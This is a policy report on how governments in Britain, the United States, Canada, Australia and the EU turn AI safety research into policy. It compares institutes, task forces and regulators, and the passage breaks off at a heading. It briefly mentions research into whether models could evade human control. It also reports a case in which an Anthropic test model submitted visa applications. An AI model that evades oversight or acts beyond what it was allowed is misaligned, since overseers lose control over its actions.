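# How central government bodies turn AI safety research into policy while weighing public safety, innovation, privacy, competition and foreign affairs

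## Who does the research, who makes the policy, and why they are separate

Since 2023, several governments have set up public institutes to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and study the harm such systems could do. An institute's scientists may find, for example, that a new model can guide an amateur through breaking into a company's computers. But they cannot spend public money on repairs, make banks change their defences or order the developer to hold the model back. Ministers, departments, regulators and legislatures hold those powers, and they are also responsible for economic growth, personal data, fair markets and relations with other countries. Somebody in government therefore has to decide what a test result means and whether it calls for action, and then get the rest of government to agree.

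### Institutes, regulators and the body in between

A research institute is a body, usually state-funded, that tests AI systems and studies their risks but does not make or enforce rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. Its research includes how much a model can help with a cyber attack, how well a company's safeguards hold up, and whether a model could evade human attempts to control it. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Its agreements with companies also allow tests before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House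 pivots toward safety* (2026).

Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers usually study them with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation produces a finding, which is a result together with the conditions under which the testers got it. Readers need the conditions to interpret the result. If the testers switched off a model's safeguards, for example, they measured what the model is capable of, which may be well beyond what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

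Some of the limits on an institute are legal. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the country's institute until 2026, set these out in the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute "is not a regulator", is not responsible for decisions to release a model, and depends on companies' willingness to give it access. Other limits are scientific. DSIT accepted that evaluations might miss the upper limit of a model's abilities or fail to show that safeguards work, and it ruled out labelling any system "safe".

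Even if Parliament gave the institute the power to ban models, its research would have the same limits. A team can report that a model completed a task in six attempts out of ten, but skill at running experiments gives it no special authority on how much danger a country should accept in exchange for a useful product.

A regulator is a body with legal powers to make or enforce rules, and the law often protects it from ministers' instructions. One example is the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies in Britain. The protection has limits. Ministers replaced the authority's head in January 2025 after judging its plans to promote growth insufficient, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

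The counterpart body is the unit in central government that receives research on AI risk and is responsible for turning it into policy. No country uses the term as an official title. Britain's closest current equivalent is probably the prime minister's AI Taskforce, which dates from July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) sets out its remit. The closest equivalent in the United States may be the task force described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

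Leaving each department to read the institute's reports for itself is a problem because a finding about AI rarely concerns only one department, and officials tend to interpret it in light of their own department's purpose.

### Five mandates

A mandate is a purpose that a law or government assigns to a public body. Five mandates come up repeatedly when governments decide what to do about AI risk.

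| Mandate | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety: protecting people from serious harm, national security included | Home Office; Ministry of Defence; National Cyber Security Centre | Homeland Security; Department of War; Treasury (for finance) | Public Safety Canada; Communications Security Establishment |
| Innovation: helping firms and researchers to develop new technology, and people to use it | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade; Cabinet Office (AI strategy) | Department of Commerce; White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
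| Privacy: protecting personal data and people's say over its use | Information Commissioner's Office | Federal Trade Commission, in part; state authorities | Office of the Privacy Commissioner |
| Competition: keeping markets open to rivals | Competition and Markets Authority | Federal Trade Commission; Department of Justice | Competition Bureau |
| Foreign affairs: managing relations and agreements with other states | Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | Department of State | Global Affairs Canada |

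The British column reflects a reorganisation in July 2026. The prime minister split up DSIT and moved AI strategy and the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The American public safety entry reflects the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in which the president gave the Treasury, the War Department and Homeland Security a joint task on the secure deployment of frontier models.

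The boundaries are looser than a table can show. For instance, the US Commerce and State Departments co-hosted the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, according to NIST's announcement. In Britain and Canada, the privacy and competition authorities have their own statutory powers, so a minister who wants their agreement usually has to persuade them.

### Six steps from research to policy

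Research becomes policy in six steps: question, finding, judgement, choice of instrument, settlement between mandates, and action and review. To see how the steps connect, suppose fraudsters have started calling banks using AI-generated voices, and officials in an interior ministry want to know how bad this could get.

The officials first ask the research institute whether the newest voice models can get past a bank's telephone identity checks. The wording matters because no bank could use the answer to a broader question, such as whether voice models are dangerous.

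The institute builds a mock call centre, hires experienced bank staff and has a model place 200 calls. The model gets into the customer's account 60 times, while human actors with the same personal details get in 20 times. Alongside these results, the testers record that they had switched off the developer's safeguards and supplied each customer's address and date of birth, and that the bank staff had no software for detecting synthetic speech.

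The counterpart body takes over when judgement is needed. Its staff have to work out what 60 calls in 200 means outside the mock call centre. That depends on how many criminals could get hold of a model without safeguards, how many already have stolen personal details, and how many banks rely on a phone check alone. Suppose they conclude that the threat to smaller banks is real and near, and that waiting a year for better evidence would do more harm than acting on what they have.

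The staff then choose a policy instrument, which is any means by which government changes behaviour: guidance, a standard, a voluntary agreement, a purchasing condition, a regulation or a statute. They could publish guidance for banks within weeks, but banks could ignore it. The staff could also ask developers to agree to block impersonation, but this wouldn't affect developers who refused. The staff decide to draft a regulation that would require every bank to run detection software on its calls.

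Other departments and regulators now see the draft and begin to reconcile their mandates. The privacy regulator objects that the software would store recordings of customers' voices. The competition authority says that only two firms sell software good enough to satisfy the rule, so small banks would have to pay whatever those two charge. The business ministry does not want the rule to lock customers of a start-up that makes synthetic voices for people who have lost their own out of their accounts. The foreign ministry wants to warn the allied country where the model's developer is based. After some weeks they agree on a different rule. Banks must add a second check that does not depend on the voice, but they may choose which one, and nobody has to store recordings. They also agree to give the allied government a week's notice.

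The last steps are action and review. The financial regulator brings the rule into force. The counterpart body sets a date nine months later for the institute to repeat the 200 calls, using the latest models and with the new check in place. If the model still gets in 60 times, the rule has failed and the officials need another one.

In practice, officials often favour a particular policy instrument before any finding arrives, and departments start bargaining as soon as they hear of a draft. The division of labour is still fairly clear. The institute does the testing, at the start and again at review, and its scientists can explain to the counterpart body how far a result applies. The other decisions need political authority, which the scientists do not have.

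### How Britain came to divide the work

In April 2023 the British government announced an AI taskforce with £100 million to spend. According to Ritchie and colleagues, its first purpose was to give the country its own AI capabilities and bring safe models into wide use. The emphasis moved towards risk in June, when Ian Hogarth became its chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned against a careless race to build ever more general AI. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government confirmed that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

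The Taskforce's safety research and evaluations moved into the institute. Two other jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and building up Britain's AI capabilities, both serve innovation and stayed in DSIT "as policy functions". DSIT said much less about who would make policy on risk. The institute was to work with other parts of government, such as the department's new Central AI Risk Function, and keep them up to date on developments at the frontier. DSIT had specified the research role in some detail, but did not specify in the founding paper what the Function had to do with this information, or by when.

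The main reason ministers and officials gave for keeping research apart from regulation was that they did not yet know enough. Shortly before the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate" and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. He also thought companies should not be the only ones testing their models, and an institute that tested but did not regulate met both concerns. DSIT added that only governments could test for some national security dangers, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

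Another reason for the separation was that the institute would depend on companies for access to frontier models. The leading developers had already pledged this access to the Taskforce. DSIT also hoped that the institute could serve as a "trusted intermediary". Developers had no clear channel for telling government what they knew, and competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell one another. Companies are probably more open with scientists than with inspectors who can fine them, and much of the case for separation seems to rest on this, though DSIT did not put it so bluntly.

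Britain also already had regulators, and for several years its governments had preferred to let them deal with uses of AI in their own fields. In a March 2023 white paper, the Sunak government called it "premature" to take specific action on the underlying models. An institute with rule-making powers would have conflicted with that policy.

These are decent reasons to start with research but weaker reasons to stop there, because "understand first" doesn't specify when a government has understood enough. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained in 2023 that the white paper's approach would mean "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". In February 2024 the government itself expected that all countries would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but said it was too early to introduce them. Labour promised such rules and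 won the election that July. Ritchie and colleagues found that a year later it still had not delivered them.

Relying on friendly companies also carries a risk. Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest compared the institutes and reported fears of regulatory capture, as summarised by Iyer (2024) in *From Safety to Innovation*. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. An institute has no rules to weaken, but its staff could still judge a company leniently if they hope to see its next model.

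Arrangements other than separation can also work. Araujo, Fort and Guest left the European Union's AI Office out of their first group of institutes because it has a much stronger mandate, with regulatory powers under the AI Act.

### The renamings of 2025

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, attributed the change to a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that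 his department was dealing with those subjects through other programmes.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which DSIT listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's early priorities for evaluation. The institute did keep its job of supplying evidence to policymakers.

The American change went further. The US AI Safety Institute, like the British one, dated from November 2023. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its evaluations of cyber, biological and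 chemical risks. It also gained a trade and foreign policy role, representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is odd for a body whose findings those governments are supposed to trust.

In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's words support this reading of the priorities, but the list of tasks supports it less well because it still includes much of the testing of dangerous capabilities.

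The centre has since been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks almost word for word as they were in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

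The centre's distance from policymakers has been harder to deal with than its name. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official told the site that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

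## Where to place the body and what powers to give it

The White House official who wanted the American centre's leaders closer to the president was relying on an old idea about government, that people who work near the top can more easily get other departments to act. But staff at the centre of government rarely have their own laboratories or legal powers, and their work can stop when the leader loses interest or leaves office.

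Governments now do AI risk work in six kinds of places: the centre of government, temporary task forces, standards agencies, innovation ministries, advisory institutes that serve every department, and regulators. Only the British and American task forces come close to being counterpart bodies. Elsewhere, governments have assigned research or enforcement to a specific body but left the work of turning research into policy to the surrounding ministry or to several ministries.

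### The centre of government

Rishi Sunak created DSIT in 2023 so that science and technology issues could reach the Cabinet without first being subject to the priorities of a business, education or culture ministry, as Ball (2026) recounted in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Andy Burnham abolished it in his first week as prime minister. He set up the AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. He also moved responsibility for the institute to the new office.

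Several people are in charge of the Taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office, it reports to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who attends Cabinet but is not a full member. Its chair, Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce works alongside Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, and the prime minister has a separate adviser on AI. In August Ollie Ilott, who previously ran the institute, became the director general leading the Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

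A worrying finding can therefore reach the prime minister by at least two short routes, through Vallance and through Romeo. But this arrangement also makes it easy for each of these people to assume that another is dealing with it. Neither of the Cabinet Office's July announcements made any of them responsible for answering the institute's warnings.

The Taskforce's remit is mostly about growth. It is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country" and lead the adoption of AI across the public sector. Narayan's statement mentions security only in the phrase "secure our country", and Vallance's does not mention it. The Taskforce does have the institute nearby, and its "fundamental purpose" of directing the government's AI strategy is broad enough to include risk. But officials whose success depends on getting hospitals and councils to use AI may not welcome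 a finding that adoption should wait.

The Cabinet Office cited the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce as a model, calling it "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister". The comparison is limited. The taskforce was part of the business department, and its connection to Downing Street was through its chair, Kate Bingham, who reported to the prime minister. It also had a large budget and one kind of product to buy, and its success could be measured in doses. Officials deciding whether an AI model's hacking skills justify new rules for hospitals have no such measure. They also need the consent of departments whose money and powers they don't control.

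The Government Digital Service, which Britain set up in 2011 to modernise online public services, is a closer precedent. Ball attributed much of its early success to the Cabinet Office's power, which let the service overrule reluctant departments. Burnham has now moved it to the culture department, which Ball described as traditionally "a minnow". This is one journalist's reading of one case, but it concerns the authority to overrule departments, which a counterpart body also needs.

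Some AI work moved to the centre, but responsibility for the rest was split between departments. Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the digital service, pointed out that the government's AI incubator would go to the culture department, while the business department would oversee AI adoption and preparedness as well as frontier and emerging technologies. Ball concluded that Burnham may have spread AI policy "so thinly that no one is able to grasp it", and found it unclear how much of it Narayan would oversee from day to day. The overlap is awkward for the institute's work because the Taskforce and the business department could each reasonably claim a finding about a frontier model or leave it to the other.

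Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, defended the dispersal by saying that technology was the foundation of all industry and public services, not a separate sector, so its policy belonged across government. DSIT had not been a clear success either. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed low morale, perpetual restructuring and slow progress among its problems. Still, Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers used an urgent question to press the new government on its funding and strategy for AI and science.

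Reorganising also takes time. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October, "while everyone shuffles the deckchairs". Rachel Coldicutt, another consultant, said that people in technology policy would have to speak to three times as many officials as before. A delay of a few months matters more in AI than in most fields because a developer can release a new model in that time. A British prime minister can also rearrange departments without a new Act of Parliament, so the Taskforce is no better protected from the next reorganisation than DSIT was from this one.

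### A temporary task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Other members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

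Trump announced that the group's purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. Ruberry described its main product as a report on AI's risks and opportunities that also determines what the federal government is responsible for. Clayton said the group would also prevent overregulation from stifling innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

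The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report is to cover cyber attacks and the defence of critical infrastructure, biological dangers and other "dual-use" applications (those with both harmless and harmful uses), and how to control models and who should be accountable for them.

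*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary pledge AI chief executives signed in September. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Kupor told Curi (2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*) that he would begin by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries.

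The main advantage of such a group is that its members already run parts of the government. Ferguson can open an investigation at the Federal Trade Commission, and the Treasury secretary can talk to the banks, whereas a British official in the Taskforce would have to ask another body to act. Clayton also has access to secret intelligence about what foreign states are doing with AI, and Curi reported that the administration expected him to coordinate the group much as he coordinates the intelligence agencies.

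The group's members disagree about regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have privately encouraged some oversight, according to Curi, while Sacks and Michael worry that new regulation could slow model development or reduce competition. Having both camps in one group could produce a settlement that every department accepts, or a report vague enough for both to sign. Kupor has suggested that the group may divide AI regulation among several federal agencies, which would leave the government's original coordination problem unsolved.

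Nobody has said what powers the group has. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump did not specify any, and Clayton has spoken of reviewing current law and exploring what Congress might do. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders have instead put pressure on AI companies. The group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, Stan reported, and the leaders warned every AI company that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", without saying what the consequences would be.

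Pressure led the task force's leaders and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to agree deadlines on 3 December for four central goals of the accord. The companies have until the end of December to hire external safety auditors, and they also face deadlines for internal safety controls, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The agreement came seven weeks after the first meeting, which is quick by government standards. But the accord isn't binding, and the auditors will barely have started when the task force's 120 days run out, so someone else will have to read their reports and decide what to do about a bad one.

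In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), expected the companies to fill this gap themselves. He thought Clayton would probably let the six form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and polices rules for its own members. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees such a body for stockbrokers. Nguyen warned that no one would trust the companies if they alone defined safety and judged their own work. He wanted government laboratories, public-interest groups and AI users such as banks and hospitals to join, with a government overseer to hear their complaints. That overseer would have to be permanent, so the task force needs a successor even on this fairly optimistic view.

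### A standards agency

CAISI, the American AI testing centre, belongs to NIST, an agency better suited to measurement than to regulation. One advantage of this placement is that companies are used to working with NIST on technical standards. Another is that a test method from a measurement laboratory may be accepted more widely, at home and abroad, than one from a ministry with a policy to defend.

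The centre has no power to make a developer submit a model. Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept federal review voluntary. Under the order, the government asks leading developers to provide access to their most advanced systems up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, SOFX reported. Gizmodo quoted a leaked draft from May that ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

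Even this voluntary scheme was hard to get signed. Trump cancelled a ceremony planned for 21 May, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Policy Press attributed the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, and described the cancelled draft as nearly identical to the order Trump signed in June. A few well-connected people could thus delay the scheme for about two weeks. A statute would have been harder to write, but also harder for so few people to block.

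By early October the Commerce Department had managed voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi's sources said. But some of the most sensitive work has gone to other agencies. The NSA runs the classified tests that decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the June order, and the Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. Security agencies are probably the right ones to handle secret material about cyber attacks, but this arrangement leaves the standards agency with only part of the evidence about a model and no authority to make the NSA or the Treasury share the rest.

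The centre has tried to bring departments together before. In November 2024, under its original name, it formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, with experts from several cabinet departments and agencies, as Smith (2024) reported in *US Government Team Formed to Serve as AI Watchdog*. A standards agency can coordinate specialists well when they need to agree on how to run a test, but people with more political influence have to agree on what the government should do about the result.

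Money and staff are a further weakness. In March 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the original institute, a small fraction of what Britain's now gets each year. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's gutting of agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and openness to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. If the centre's senior officials do leave for the White House, they may be better placed to turn its findings into policy, but the centre will lose some of its most experienced people.

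### An innovation ministry

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Canadian officials call it CAISI, an abbreviation the American centre also used until September 2026. The institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry for industry and research, where a dedicated office coordinates policy and deals with foreign partners.

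Most of the research happens elsewhere, in two streams. The first goes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, under an agreement in which the government pays and the investigators propose the questions. According to the *Question Period Note* that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada prepared for its minister, CIFAR had announced ten small, high-risk projects and two longer ones. The longer ones deal with AI-generated material in the courts and with models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly. The government directs the second stream, which the National Research Council runs. The council had begun 13 projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, the risks of AI agents and methods for evaluating models.

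Canada's two research streams, one commissioned by officials and one led by independent academics, are worth copying wherever the institute sits. Officials can only commission research on dangers they have thought of, and academics will sometimes think of others. But academics have little reason to spend months on a dull question that a minister needs answered by a deadline. The drawback of Canada's version is that the ministry relies on outside researchers for much of its expertise, so it may have few people of its own who can tell whether an urgent finding from abroad applies to Canada.

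Canada also lost the law that was supposed to accompany the institute. Ministers presented the institute and a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as parts of one strategy in the launch announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024). The bill would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. It lapsed less than two months later, on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and any government bill that had not passed. The institute continued to operate, but nobody had the power to enforce its findings.

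Even if the bill had passed, the choice of regulator would have been a problem. The innovation minister, who is responsible for Canada's AI industry, would have administered the law and decided when to investigate and penalise that industry, with help from a commissioner from the same ministry. Critics wanted an independent regulator instead. The ministry's closeness to industry is useful for other purposes, such as the institute's agreement with the Canadian developer Cohere on safety research and testing.

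In 2026 the government published a new strategy, *AI for All*, with another C$50 million to expand the institute. It also promised a certification scheme to help people identify trustworthy AI products, work on watermarking AI-generated content, a new consumer privacy law and online safety legislation, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. Other parts of the strategy concern elections, policing and intelligence, which the innovation ministry is not responsible for. Digital Watch took this breadth as a sign that AI governance was no longer confined to innovation policy. If so, the innovation ministry is an increasingly odd choice to coordinate it, unless the prime minister backs it in disputes with other ministries.

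### An adviser to every portfolio

Australia's AI Safety Institute also belongs to an industry ministry, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but it has a different job. It employs its own technical specialists, works with the Australian Signals Directorate (the electronic intelligence and cyber security agency) and the national science agency, CSIRO, and advises regulators and departments across government. The government regards its laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, discrimination and workers' rights as largely technology-neutral, meaning they apply to AI without mentioning it. On this view, existing regulators mainly need someone to explain what AI systems can now do.

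This arrangement is cheap and quick to set up, and it suits harms that an existing regulator already covers. If the institute found that an AI shopping assistant was steering customers towards worse deals, the consumer regulator would already have the investigators, legal powers and decades of case law to deal with it, and would need only technical help. A separate unit, the National AI Centre, turns the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses and the public, so the institute's scientists don't have to write it.

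This arrangement works less well for a danger that no single department is responsible for. If a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the health, customs, policing and research authorities could each deal with part of the problem, and each could sensibly wait for the others. The institute supports "a coordinated and coherent approach" across portfolios, but it cannot make one department act first or settle a dispute between two of them. That work falls either to the industry minister, who has no special authority over colleagues, or to the Cabinet, case by case.

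### A regulator with its own experts

The European Union's AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can compel a company to cooperate. It is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its units cover safety, compliance, research and innovation policy, and it has a lead scientific adviser. By 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including technical specialists, lawyers and policy officials.

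The EU AI Office's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, and formally belong to the Commission. They cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Office first asks a developer for documents. If these are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Act delayed this power until 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' obligations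 began.

When experts and enforcers work in one organisation, they can act on a finding without first persuading a separate ministry. The experts know what evidence a legal case needs, and the lawyers can ask them what a test result means. Statutory powers also last when political priorities change. The Commission could rename or reorganise the Office, but the powers would remain until the European Parliament and the member states' governments changed the law.

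The Office's legal powers also have disadvantages. Companies have reason to be guarded with an office that can fine them, which is probably part of why Britain kept its institute out of regulation. Enforcement decisions have to survive in court, so officials may wait for stronger proof than a minister would need before issuing a warning. The Office is a strong regulator but only part of a counterpart body, because it can use its powers only for the purposes in the Act, which leaves national security and military uses to the member states. If it found that a model made attacks on power stations much easier, it could act against the model's developer, but national governments and the companies that run the power stations would have to protect them.

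### Powers that the location does not supply

These arrangements are too new for their results to show which placement is best. The British Taskforce is less than five months old, the American one is two months old, and the Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August. Governments therefore have to choose based on how each arrangement is designed and on a few older cases, such as the Government Digital Service.

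On that basis, a country with a strong prime minister or president should probably put the counterpart body at the centre of government, make it small and permanent, and leave testing to the institute and enforcement to regulators. The hardest part is getting departments with different mandates to agree, and only the centre has regular authority over all of them. Where the centre is weak, as in many coalition governments, a powerful interior or finance ministry might be a better home than a unit in the leader's office that ministers from other parties ignore.

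The body needs specific powers as well as an office near the leader. It should be able to put a finding before ministers by a fixed date, even if the responsible department isn't ready. In Britain, ministers could settle such cases in the Cabinet committee on AI. The body also needs a few technical staff who don't work for the institute. Ten people who understand evaluations could question a result, notice when the test conditions matter and explain it to a sceptical Treasury, whereas a second laboratory would only duplicate the institute's work. A modest budget would let the body pay for urgent repairs, such as closing a security hole in hospital software, before departments agree on who should fund them.

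It is harder to decide who, if anyone, should have compulsory powers over companies. Without such powers, the government depends on developers' goodwill, as Britain and the United States do now. But if a unit in the leader's office could order a company to withdraw a model, the company's friends would lobby the leader, as they did over the American order in May. It seems safer for the legislature to give such powers to a regulator, and for the counterpart body to have the right to request a decision from it. The regulator would have to publish the reasons for its decision, including any refusal.

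The body's founders should also plan for its end. A temporary task force can be a good start if every recommendation has a named owner before the members return to their other jobs. A short statute setting out a permanent body's duties would make abolishing it slower and more public. One minister should answer to the legislature for what the body does with findings, and the institute should be free to publish its own results so that a unit with a growth target cannot suppress inconvenient ones.

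The table shows what each arrangement offered in December 2026.

| Placement and example | Authority over departments | Technical staff | Legal powers over companies | Lifespan | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of government: Britain's AI Taskforce | Strong while the prime minister backs it | Can call on the AI Security Institute's 100 or more, in the same office | None; works through regulators and Parliament | Until a prime minister reorganises; DSIT lasted three years | AI minister and Cabinet Secretary; the chair answers to the prime minister |
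| Temporary task force: US Super Intelligence Force | Strong where members run the agencies concerned, weak where they disagree | Borrowed from agencies and the president's science advisers | None announced; relies on a voluntary accord and pressure | 120 days from 15 October 2026 | President and chief of staff |
| Standards agency: US CAISSI | None; can bring specialists together | Own testers, but the NSA runs the classified tests | None; developers volunteer their models | The agency is permanent; the centre's name and priorities change with the politics | Commerce secretary |
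| Innovation ministry: Canada's institute | Little outside the ministry | Mostly outside researchers, through CIFAR and the National Research Council | None since the AI bill lapsed | Five-year budget from 2024, with more money in 2026 | AI minister, to Parliament |
| Adviser to every portfolio: Australia's institute | None; advises and persuades | In-house specialists, with help from the Signals Directorate and CSIRO | None; existing regulators keep theirs | Continuing part of a department | Industry minister for the advice; each regulator for its own decisions |
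| Regulator with its own experts: EU AI Office | None over national governments | In-house experts among more than 125 staff | Can demand documents, test models, order recalls and impose fines, through the Commission | Powers last until legislators amend the AI Act | The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament and the EU courts |

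## Getting research into government

Even a counterpart body with good technical staff and a place close to the prime minister can act on a finding only if officials receive it in time and understand it. Research reaches government by six main routes: questions that officials commission, regular briefings, secondments, people who hold posts in both research and government, published warnings and formal alerts. AI institutes are too young to provide much evidence of how each route fails. Britain's response to COVID-19 is a useful substitute because a public inquiry under Baroness Hallett heard from the scientists, officials and ministers who used most of these routes.

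Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, examined the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a committee that brings together experts from government, universities and industry during a crisis. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Hallett thought it worked well. Many of the faults she found were in how the government asked for advice and used it.

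### Commissioned questions

Commissioning research is simple in principle. An official writes down a question and the decision that depends on it. Somebody checks that the scientists can answer the question and that no other department has already asked it. The scientists then report by an agreed date.

Most of this went wrong in early 2020. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser and now chair of the AI Taskforce, told the inquiry that officials often asked questions "too granular for the evidence that was available". Requests to model very specific scenarios overwhelmed the epidemiologists. Other groups received questions so vague that they had to rewrite them first, which delayed the advice. Departments also went straight to SAGE's sub-groups, sometimes with almost impossible deadlines.

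The scientists often didn't know what the government was trying to achieve, either. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist, said his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because its members weren't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. An AI institute could easily make the same mistake. If its staff assume no minister would ask a company to delay a model, they may never study what a three-month delay would achieve.

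England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, thought that senior scientists and policymakers should have sorted the requests together from the start. In the summer of 2020, the government's Covid-19 Taskforce and the Government Office for Science began to do something like this by screening and tracking requests. From December the head of the taskforce attended SAGE meetings, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies were conceivable. The secretariat for the European Union's ethics advisers similarly works out with colleagues exactly what is needed before the advisers begin, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. In an equivalent body for AI, this would be a good job for the few technical staff who don't work for the institute.

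An AI institute should also give some advice without being asked, as Canada's academic research stream can. Scotland's advisory group did about 80 per cent of its work on request, and advised ministers unasked on eight occasions. An AI institute needs the same freedom to choose some of its own questions, and the counterpart body should have to read the unrequested advice too.

### Regular briefings

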